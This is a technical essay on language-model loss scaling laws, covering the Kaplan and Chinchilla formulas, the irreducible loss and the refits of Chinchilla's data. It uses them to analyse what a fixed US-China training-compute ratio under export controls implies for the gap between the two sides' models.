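# Loss scaling laws with an irreducible loss, and what a fixed compute ratio implies for AI capability

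## The claim about a fixed compute ratio, and the terms it needs

A loss scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, to the resources used to train it. The main resource is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. Over many orders of magnitude, the loss falls smoothly as compute rises, and each tenfold increase reduces it by less than the last. Researchers commonly describe this curve as a power law plus a constant. The power law is the part of the loss that more compute can reduce, and the constant, called the irreducible loss, is the value the loss approaches as compute grows.

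In October 2022 the United States banned the export to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the ban relied on the scaling laws. The reasoning was that if larger training runs kept producing better models, nobody could compete for long without the most advanced chips.

Controls of this kind slow a rival without stopping it. Suppose they hold China's developers to a constant fraction of American training compute, say one tenth, while both sides train larger and larger models. The compute ratio r (the stronger side's training compute divided by the weaker side's) then stays at 10. Does the gap between the two sides' best models stay the same, shrink or widen?

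### Two claims about diminishing returns

One answer is that the gap closes. Kevin Xu gave it on 18 November 2024 in *What Does Hitting Scaling Law Limit Mean for US-China AI Competition*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnected. News outlets had just reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were getting smaller gains than they had hoped for from their largest training runs. Xu thought that the controls kept Chinese AI one to two years behind, mainly because large numbers of advanced chips help most in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If scaling up stops being worth the expense, he argued, the controls' effect weakens "by roughly the same pace as the diminishing scaling law itself". But he called the premise "a big if", thought a near-term limit unlikely, and expected the controls to lose force gradually.

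By February 2026 the claim was no longer hedged. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", so strict controls would lose American firms the Chinese market for little gain. It cited modest progress on selected benchmarks, models that users can hardly tell apart, and a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5, that codes about as well as its American rivals and relies on Chinese chips. None of this evidence is a loss curve, and the claim of a wall has not held up well, since models released later in 2026 made large gains on hard benchmarks.

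Both essays also fail to distinguish diminishing returns from a loss that stops following the power law, or from a loss that keeps falling while useful capability stops improving. The power law itself predicts diminishing returns at every scale. Xu's plain-language version of the law, that capabilities improve in proportion to compute and data, makes these expected diminishing returns look like a breakdown.

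The opposing claim is that a lead in compute keeps its value. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) agrees with nearly everything Xu says about individual models, and expected Chinese developers to match American ones within the year. It argues that the lead still matters for deployment. A country with less compute can still train a frontier model, since even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training such models. But the number of "virtual employees" an economy can run is proportional to its compute, so an economy with ten times the compute can run ten times as many. This argument doesn't depend on a scaling law, and RAND and Xu could both be right.

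CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, comes closer to contradicting Xu. Harithas thinks China can already gather enough chips in one place to match the largest American training runs, which use about 100,000 processors, and may keep up as runs grow to several hundred thousand. But he expects that by 2030, if the trend continues, a single frontier model will need millions, and a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestically made chips will no longer be enough to compete. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argued along similar lines in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic told Washington in a paper that closing the loopholes now could secure a lasting lead.

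The loss curve can help settle a disagreement about whether a constant compute ratio hurts the side with less compute more or less over time. It hurts more if each new generation of models needs a threshold of compute that this side cannot reach, and less if a tenth of the compute is enough to train a model nearly as good.

### Whether the ratio is constant

A constant r is an idealisation, and the evidence for it depends on what one counts. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes something very similar, with shares of the world's advanced chips staying about the same from 2024 through 2027. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, and *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, by Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), estimate the national totals but don't project them forward.

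| Estimate | What it counts | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Accelerators at the end of 2025, not weighted by performance | 14.3 million to 4.6 million, about 3 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project | Share of advanced chips, 2024 | 75% to 15%, or 5 to 1 |
| RAND | Share of total compute capacity | 77% to 12%, about 6 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Where AI compute since 2022 ended up | 72% to about 10%, about 7 to 1 |
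| Phillips-Robins and Tan | Stock of chips weighted by performance, 2026 | 9 to 1 up to 12 to 1 |

The figures vary widely. RAND's text gives "roughly 10 times", but its chart does not support that. The CSIS figure is low because it counts weak and strong chips equally.

The compute ratio is less stable when measured by domestic chip production. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire compared the computing power of the chips that Huawei, China's leading designer, and Nvidia make each year. On deliberately generous assumptions (800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027), Huawei's output is 5, 4 and 2 per cent of Nvidia's, or ratios of 20, 25 and 50 to 1 in Nvidia's favour. On his median assumptions, which halve the chip counts, Huawei's share starts below 3 per cent and falls to 1 per cent by 2027. A later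 Epoch AI estimate, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), falls between his two cases. It puts Huawei's 2026 production at 1.5 million chips, equal to about 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100, against 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. That is just under 4 per cent, and Huawei's share could be around 1 per cent through 2028 if it has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

The trend in chip quality has turned as well. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the gap between the best Western and the best Chinese chip had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Epoch AI now puts the on-paper gap between the two companies' chips at almost seven and expects about 17.5 by 2027. (The threefold figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the sevenfold one for 4-bit, so part of the jump is a change of yardstick.)

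China's total compute has stayed much closer to America's than these production figures would suggest because China has other sources, all of them affected by politics. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. Chinese firms also rent chips in foreign data centres. Rimjhim Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites Institute for Progress figures showing that renting could supply a quarter of China's capacity by the end of 2026, though an American rule of November 2026 aims to stop it. Washington also agreed in December 2025 to license sales of Nvidia's H200, and McGuire estimated that three million of them would give China more computing power in one year than it could otherwise make annually until 2028 or 2029. But Financial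 Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia said in November 2026 that it was no longer shipping them, with some 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

Some policy proposals would hold the ratio constant. John Moolenaar (2025), who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed in an August letter to the Commerce Secretary that China's aggregate compute be capped at 10 per cent of America's, and Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest a target of 8 or 9 to 1. Either rule would require a reliable count of chips, but estimates of Huawei's 2025 output alone range from 200,000 (the US government) to 800,000 (Epoch AI). Moolenaar's letter also asks for an "ever-widening gap" in compute, which a fixed ratio does produce as long as both sides grow. At 10 to 1, for example, the gap is 9 units when China has 1 unit and 90 when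 it has 10. This does not establish whether the gap in model capability also widens.

National totals are only a proxy for r, which is a ratio between training runs. A country with a tenth of another's chips can put most of them into one run, and Harithas expects China to do this. On one measure, China's progress in concentrating its chips looks slow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

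Still, the constant ratio is worth analysing, partly because it corresponds to a fixed delay when both sides' compute grows at the same constant rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. If both sides keep that pace, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute reaches the rival's present scale after ln 10 / ln 4.1, or about 1.6, years. This delay is within Xu's range of one to two years.

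### Loss, entropy and the difference between them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprise of the token that does come next is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. Surprise is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A token with probability one half has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and a token with probability one in a hundred has a surprise of 4.6 nats.

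Cross-entropy loss, L, is the average surprise per token over a stretch of real text, normally text the model did not see in training:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where N is the number of tokens and q is the model's probability. Lower is better. A loss of 2 nats per token means that the model gives the right token a probability of e⁻², about 13.5 per cent, in the geometric mean.

Developers cut text into tokens differently, so comparing their models by nats per token can mislead. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the loss by ln 2, which converts it to bits, and then by the average number of bytes in a token. At four bytes per token, a loss of 2 nats per token is 0.72 bits per byte. A model that predicts the text equally well but averages five bytes per token would have a loss of 2.5 nats per token, which is 25 per cent higher.

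Some of the surprise is nobody's fault. If the next token really is uncertain, and the true probabilities are p, even a predictor that knows them pays the entropy

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

on average. A model that uses probabilities q in place of p pays −Σ p(x) ln q(x), which is its expected loss. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) splits that expected loss in two:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln (p/q)

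loss = entropy + KL divergence

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise per token from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

This identity is a theorem, but applying it to scaling laws requires an assumption. Researchers get the irreducible loss E by fitting a curve, and people often interpret it as the entropy of the text. If it is the entropy, then the reducible loss R = L − E equals the KL divergence exactly, and it measures how far the model still is from the true distribution of the text. If the fitted E is too high or too low, R is off by the same amount.

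### A coin and two models

All the quantities are known for a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Suppose a weaker model gives heads a probability of 60 per cent on each toss, and a stronger model gives it 65 per cent. The coin's entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.6109 nats per toss. The weaker model's loss is −(0.7 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.4), and the stronger model's is −(0.7 ln 0.65 + 0.3 ln 0.35).

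| | Probability of heads | Loss (nats per toss) | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True coin | 70% | 0.6109 | 0 |
| Stronger model | 65% | 0.6165 | 0.0056 |
| Weaker model | 60% | 0.6325 | 0.0216 |

The multiplicative gap, the weaker model's reducible loss divided by the stronger model's, is 3.8. But the absolute gap, the difference between their losses, is only 0.016 nats, or 2.6 per cent of the total loss. The multiplicative gap is about four because the stronger model's error in the probability is half as large, and for small errors the KL divergence grows with the square of the error.

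The absolute gap depends only on the two losses, but calculating the multiplicative gap also requires the entropy, and the result is sensitive to that value. Estimating the coin's entropy as 0.600 gives a ratio of 2.0, while estimating it as 0.615 gives almost 12.

### What a floor does to a straight line

Suppose the reducible loss follows a power law in compute, R = A·C^(−γ), where γ is the compute exponent and A is a constant. Taking logarithms gives ln R = ln A − γ ln C, which is a straight line with slope −γ on a log-log plot. Multiplying compute by a factor k therefore always divides R by k^γ.

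The total loss is L = E + A·C^(−γ), and its logarithm does not simplify. Its curve on the same chart has slope −γ·R/L, which goes to zero as the reducible part R becomes a smaller share of the total. In the invented numbers below, E is 2 nats and each hundredfold increase in compute halves R, so γ is about 0.15.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Slope of its line | Total loss | Slope of its curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
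| 1 | 1.000 | −0.15 | 3.000 | −0.050 |
| 100 | 0.500 | −0.15 | 2.500 | −0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.250 | −0.15 | 2.250 | −0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.125 | −0.15 | 2.125 | −0.009 |

On log-log axes, the total loss curve flattens as it approaches the irreducible loss of 2, which can look like a wall even though the scaling law hasn't changed. Subtracting 2 from every point makes the line straight again. This works only if the irreducible loss is known accurately, because a slightly wrong value bends the line near its lower end, where the largest and most expensive models are.

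Two developers whose compute stays in a fixed ratio r remain ln r apart on the horizontal axis as they both scale up. On the straight line, that distance always corresponds to the same drop, so the ratio of their reducible losses stays at r^γ. On the flattening curve, the drop between them shrinks as they scale up.

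## The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas for loss

Researchers estimate the exponent γ and the irreducible loss E by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to their losses. Two such studies are still the main references. OpenAI's 2020 formula has no irreducible loss, while DeepMind's 2022 formula, named after its Chinchilla model, adds an irreducible loss to the power law.

### Kaplan's power laws

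In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They used text from WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to by October 2018. It contained about 23 billion tokens, of which the researchers held back 660 million for testing. A standard run processed 131 billion tokens, almost six passes through the collection.

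When only one resource limited a model, its loss followed a power law in that resource:

L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters

L = (D_c/D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens

L = (C_c/C)^0.050, where C is the training compute, split in the best way between model size and data

The constants are about 8.8×10¹³ parameters, 5.4×10¹³ tokens and 3.1×10⁸ petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 8.64×10¹⁹ operations, so C_c is about 2.7×10²⁸ FLOP. Each constant is the quantity at which its formula gives a loss of 1 nat. Kaplan and colleagues attached no fundamental meaning to these values, which depend on the tokenization. The exponents matter more because they determine how quickly the loss falls. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5 per cent, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues also derived the compute exponent from a separate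 formula for how loss falls during training, which gave 0.054, close to the 0.050 they had measured.

These formulas have no floor, so with enough compute the third one gives a loss arbitrarily close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this was impossible, and wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss" because natural language has non-zero entropy. But their compute trend stayed straight over eight orders of magnitude, and they saw no sign that their models were approaching the minimum loss. They did not know the value of that minimum, but thought it was much smaller than any loss they had reached.

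A conjecture later in the same paper fits awkwardly with that judgement. Compute-efficient training needs data that grows only as about C^0.26, so the data law eventually sets a lower limit on the loss, and this limit falls more slowly with compute than the compute law's prediction. The two lines cross at about 10⁴ petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the entropy of the text, though they put an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction on the numerical values. That is not very far below the loss of about 2.3 that their formula gives for their largest model. They placed the crossing "many orders of magnitude away", but it is at 8.6×10²³ FLOP, only one and a half times what DeepMind soon used to train its Gopher model.

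They also explained the floor by imagining a string of random tokens appended to every text. These tokens would raise the loss by a constant that no model could remove, so the distance from that constant, the reducible loss R, would be a more meaningful measure than the total loss. They thought even a small decrease in R could represent a significant gain in quality.

### A constant for images, none for language

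The same group soon wrote the constant into the formula. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on images, video, captioned pictures and computer-generated mathematics problems. In these domains the loss followed

L = L_∞ + (C₀/C)^γ

where L_∞ is the irreducible loss. For images of 8×8 pixels the fit gave L_∞ = 3.13 nats per token and an exponent of 0.19. For images of 32×32 pixels it gave 2.21 and 0.10, and for video 0.95 and 0.14.

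The images allow a good estimate of the irreducible loss because the models get close to it. An 8×8 image consists of 192 tokens and has an irreducible loss of 602 nats in total, and models with about a billion parameters come within a few nats of that. The curve has visibly flattened, which constrains the fit. Henighan and colleagues also checked the result by extrapolating in the amount of data instead of compute. This gave 599 nats, compared with 602 from compute, and for 16×16 images it gave 2,013, compared with 2,023.

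They could not do the same for language. They fitted a pure power law, with an exponent of 0.048 and no constant, to losses from the models in the GPT-3 study, the largest then available, and wrote that they still could not meaningfully estimate the entropy of natural language from the data. Some of the largest of these models had also not been trained to convergence.

The fitted constant L_∞ may not equal the entropy of the data. Henighan and colleagues interpret it as the entropy by assuming that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could model the distribution exactly. In the mathematics problems, the question determines the answer, so the true entropy is zero, but on a test set harder than the training problems the fits gave constants of 0.14 (in compute) and 0.28 (in model size). The formula could still fit losses on text even if the assumption is false for text.

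Their exponents of 0.10 to 0.19 apply to the reducible loss, so they aren't directly comparable to the much smaller 0.048 for language, which applies to the total loss.

### Chinchilla's three terms

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and proposed the formula

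L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which is the loss of an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss that a transformer with N parameters would have even if perfectly trained, because a network of limited size cannot represent the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The last two terms sum to the reducible loss.

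The formula follows a standard decomposition in statistical learning theory. For two-layer networks, theory gives α = 1/2, and the convergence rate of the training algorithm suggests β = 1/2 as well. The fitted exponents are lower, about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, so adding parameters or data reduces the loss more slowly than this theory suggests.

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best division of compute, C, between model size and training data. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and picked the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOP, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss at each budget, which gave C^0.49. Third, they fitted the formula to the final losses of all these runs,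 which gave C^0.46. In all three cases, the best amount of data grows at close to the same rate as the best model size.

At fixed compute, the formula's loss plotted against the logarithm of N is the sum of a falling exponential and a rising one. This curve is symmetric only if α equals β, while a parabola is always symmetric. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that the parabola method has systematic biases when fitted to such curves.

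Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result in practice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts. They cautioned that Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test text. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), and these were their only two comparable runs at large scale.

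### Deriving the compute exponent

The Chinchilla formula has one exponent for parameters and another for data. Calculating the effect of a fixed compute ratio requires a single exponent for compute, which the formula gives when the developer splits compute optimally between parameters and data.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, which computes the prediction, uses one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, uses about twice as many operations. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND operations. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with an exact count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the exact count was between 1 per cent lower and 10 per cent higher.

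Fixing C therefore fixes D once N is chosen, since D = C/(6N). The reducible loss becomes a function of N alone:

R = A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

The first term falls as the model grows, and the second rises because a larger model leaves less compute for data. At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−α·A·N^(−α−1) + β·B·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and writing D for C/(6N) again gives

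α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

So at the optimum the model term and the data term stand in the fixed ratio β to α, whatever the budget. Solving for N, and then for D, gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The last step is to put these back into the two terms of the loss:

A/N^α = A·G^(−α)·(C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

B/D^β = B·G^β·(C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

Both terms contain the same power of C, so they add up to one power law:

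R = (A·G^(−α) + B·G^β)·(C/6)^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

Given C = 6ND, the result is exact for any compute budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contains the same closed-form solution and plots it as a perfect power law. The exponent can also be written as 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, so γ is smaller than either α or β. If α and β are equal, γ is half of each, because a developer has to spend compute on both parameters and tokens to get the full benefit of either.

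This result is exact only in the formula. In the actual training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the frontier of lowest loss for each amount of compute curved slightly, and they left this to future work.

### Two fits to the same experiments

The Chinchilla paper's values for the five parameters are not the best fit to its data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper. They recovered 245 runs, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point to within about 0.01. They then dropped five outliers, all models trained on very little data for their size, and refitted the formula.

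| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| γ = αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Growth of best model size, β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Epoch's B is about five times the original, but its larger β more than offsets this at 100 billion tokens. The data term there is 0.30 nats on the original fit and 0.20 on Epoch's. Epoch's higher E makes up for that difference, so the two formulas give nearly the same total loss.

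Two errors explain the discrepancy. First, the published paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The unrounded values survive as comments in the paper's source files. Second, Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the quantity they were minimising so small that the fitting algorithm stopped before it found the best fit. They later confirmed this to Besiroglu and colleagues.

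The early stop also explains why the original paper's confidence interval for the growth exponent of the best model size, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the study had probably used fewer than 500.

Epoch's fit is better for compute exponents, even though it relies on a digitised chart and about 60 per cent of the runs. Its growth exponent of 0.51 agrees with the results of the other two methods in the original paper. For Chinchilla's budget of 5.9×10²³ FLOP, it gives an optimum of about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the 70 billion and 1.4 trillion that DeepMind used. The original fit gives about 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens.

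Epoch's values also show what the rebalancing from Gopher to Chinchilla was worth:

| | Model term | Data term | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.182 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.974 |

Gopher was short of data, so its data term is more than twice its model term. Chinchilla's two terms are nearly equal, as the optimum requires when α and β are close. From Gopher to Chinchilla, the total loss falls by just over 1 per cent, but the reducible loss falls by 14 per cent.

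### How far E and γ move with the fit

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits the same data and gives a third set of values. It fixes the compute exponent at 1/6 (0.167), the value the formula gives if α and β are both one third. The refit uses 235 of the reconstructed runs and produces E = 1.76, with an R² of 0.9995 on the compute-optimal points (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit).

The exponent is between the two earlier values, and so is the constant. The table compares the total loss under all three fits, with the reducible part in brackets. It also includes the original formula of Kaplan and colleagues, which doesn't split the loss into reducible and irreducible parts. They used different text and a different tokenizer, so only the general shape of their formula is comparable.

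| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues | *Neural Scaling Universality* | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 2.295 (0.602) | 2.301 (0.541) | 2.306 (0.488) |
| 10²³ | 1.87 | 1.988 (0.295) | 2.011 (0.251) | 2.032 (0.215) |
| 10²⁵ | 1.48 | 1.838 (0.145) | 1.877 (0.117) | 1.912 (0.095) |
| 10²⁷ | 1.18 | 1.764 (0.071) | 1.814 (0.054) | 1.859 (0.042) |

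At 10²¹ FLOP, inside the range of the experiments, the three Chinchilla fits give the same total loss to within about 0.01 nats, which is the accuracy of Epoch's reconstruction. Their estimates of the reducible part of that loss still differ by about a fifth. Fits with a higher irreducible loss also have a steeper power law, and these two differences nearly cancel in the range of the data but not far beyond it. At 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 300,000 times the largest of the nine fixed compute budgets, the original fit gives a reducible loss 70 per cent larger than Epoch's fit does.

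If both of Epoch's exponents were too low by one standard error, 0.02, γ would rise by only 0.01, to 0.188. But the standard errors understate the uncertainty somewhat, because they are calculated as if the data were right, which is open to question.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that nobody outside DeepMind can be sure how many parameters the Chinchilla models had. The original paper lists parameter counts and dimensions for 50 models, but a standard formula applied to the dimensions never gives the listed count. The two differ by 7.4 per cent on average and by up to 15.2 per cent. A modified formula matches 44 of the 50 listed counts. Refitting the law with each version of the counts left all five of its parameters unchanged within their error bars, and the best ratio of data to model size stayed at about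 20 tokens per parameter.

The researchers then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes little besides A, so that kind of error barely affects γ. Random noise mostly widens the error bars. A bias that stretches or compresses the range of model sizes is more serious, because α changes in inverse proportion to the stretch.

Adding a constant to every parameter count also distorts the fitted α and E. As Schaeffer and colleagues varied the constant from about minus 40 million to plus 40 million parameters, α rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and E from 1.565 to 1.897, while β showed no trend. Combined with Epoch's β of 0.366, those values of α put γ anywhere from 0.13 to 0.21. The extremes are severe, since subtracting 40 million parameters leaves the smallest model, which has 42 million, with only about 2 million. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners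 can still rely on Chinchilla, but their conclusion concerns the ratio of tokens to parameters, which is needed to plan a training run, and doesn't extend to the value of E.

The form of the law is also uncertain. In the Chinchilla formula the model and data terms simply add, so extra text reduces the loss of a small model exactly as much as that of a large one. Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula for N and D raises the sum of two such terms to a power, so the benefit of data depends on model size. *Skaling* (2026) combines this coupling with Chinchilla's exponents. On a set of training runs called Farseer, the coupled law had roughly half the error of Chinchilla's for models inside the fitted range, 0.41 against 0.77. On far extrapolation the errors were 2.32 and 2.46, a difference within the uncertainty. But on a version of the set labelled "L-shape", the far-extrapolation error was 1.57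 for the coupled law and 9.82 for Chinchilla's.

The derivation of γ still works when an outer power couples the N and D terms. If the expression inside the power is a sum of two power laws, its minimum under C = 6ND is a power law in C. Raising that minimum to the outer power gives another power law in C with a different exponent.

### Why Kaplan's exponent and allocation differ

Kaplan's exponent is 0.050, while Chinchilla's is 0.155 to 0.178. Most of the difference comes from the irreducible loss constant in Chinchilla's formula. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), Chinchilla's exponent applies only to the reducible loss, and a pure power law fitted to the same data has an exponent of about 0.05.

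The original Chinchilla fit supports this. Over the range of the fixed budgets, from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOP, its total loss falls from 3.02 to 2.20, an average exponent of 0.051. The curve bends, but a straight line between its two ends on log-log axes is only 2.6 per cent too high in the middle. Someone with data from a range like this could easily miss the irreducible loss. The straight trend that Kaplan and colleagues saw over eight orders of magnitude is harder to explain this way, although much of their range lies below 6×10¹⁸ FLOP, in very small models for which the Chinchilla formula may not hold.

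The disagreement about how to divide compute between model size and training data had larger practical consequences. Kaplan and colleagues found that, as compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following them would train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, both would grow about threefold.

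Hoffmann and colleagues offered two reasons for the difference. First, the earlier study trained every model on the same schedule, with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) falling towards zero at the end, and used losses from the middle of those runs as estimates for shorter runs. A model stopped halfway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends there, so this method makes short training look less effective than it is. Second, the earlier models were much smaller, many of them under 100 million parameters.

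Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested these explanations by reproducing the Kaplan result on two datasets and then changing one thing after another. They found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential, which counts against the first explanation. The difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results came from leaving out the compute cost of the last layer, from the length of the warmup (the initial phase when the learning rate rises) and from optimiser settings that should change with model size. After they corrected these, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla's.

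Kaplan and colleagues left vocabulary parameters out of their counts because this gave cleaner trends. Their compute figures therefore omit the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For small models, the omitted parameters are most of the network. Their smallest standard shape, with two layers and a width of 128, has about 0.4 million parameters by their count, but the embedding table, which gives each of the 50,257 tokens its own list of 128 numbers, adds another 6.4 million. In a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table is only 5 per cent of the total. Going from the small model to the large one multiplies the size by about 3,750 on the Kaplan count and by about 230 on the full count.

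*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) extends this explanation with a simulation. It uses the Chinchilla formula to generate synthetic training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and counts parameters as Kaplan did. The best model size then grows with compute with an exponent close to 0.73. The parameter count and the small models are therefore enough to produce the Kaplan allocation even when the Chinchilla formula is correct. A simulation can't establish that nothing else affected the original runs, and Porian and colleagues found that warmup and tuning mattered. Both studies still identify the vocabulary parameters as a cause of the discrepancy and support Chinchilla's allocation.

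The reducible loss falls with exponent γ only if the developer follows the optimal allocation. If the Chinchilla formula is correct and a developer scales by the Kaplan rule, the model term shrinks as C^(−0.73α) but the data term shrinks only as C^(−0.27β), so the data term dominates at large budgets. On Epoch's fit, the reducible loss then falls with an exponent of about 0.10 instead of 0.178, so a tenfold increase in compute removes 20 per cent of it instead of 34 per cent.

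## What a fixed compute ratio does to the loss gap

Compute-optimal training makes the reducible loss a single power law in compute, R = K·C^(−γ), where K is a constant. Suppose the stronger developer trains with compute C and the weaker one with C/r. Both use the same text and the same methods, and both split their compute optimally between parameters and tokens. Then

R_strong = K·C^(−γ)

R_weak = K·(C/r)^(−γ) = r^γ·R_strong

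### A constant ratio and a shrinking difference

Dividing one line by the other gives the multiplicative gap, r^γ. This gap doesn't depend on compute C, so the weaker developer's reducible loss is the same multiple of the stronger one's at every scale. Because γ is small, that multiple depends only weakly on r. The table covers the range of compute ratios that estimates of American and Chinese chips suggest.

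| Compute ratio r | r^γ, Epoch's fit (γ = 0.178) | r^γ, original Chinchilla fit (γ = 0.155) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.71 | 1.59 |
| 50 | 2.01 | 1.83 |

Raising the compute ratio from 10:1 to 20:1 would take a very large change in policy, but on Epoch's fit it would raise the multiple only from 1.51 to 1.71.

Subtracting gives the absolute gap:

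L_weak − L_strong = (E + R_weak) − (E + R_strong) = R_strong·(r^γ − 1)

The irreducible loss E cancels, and the bracket is constant when r is constant. The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to R_strong, as C^(−γ).

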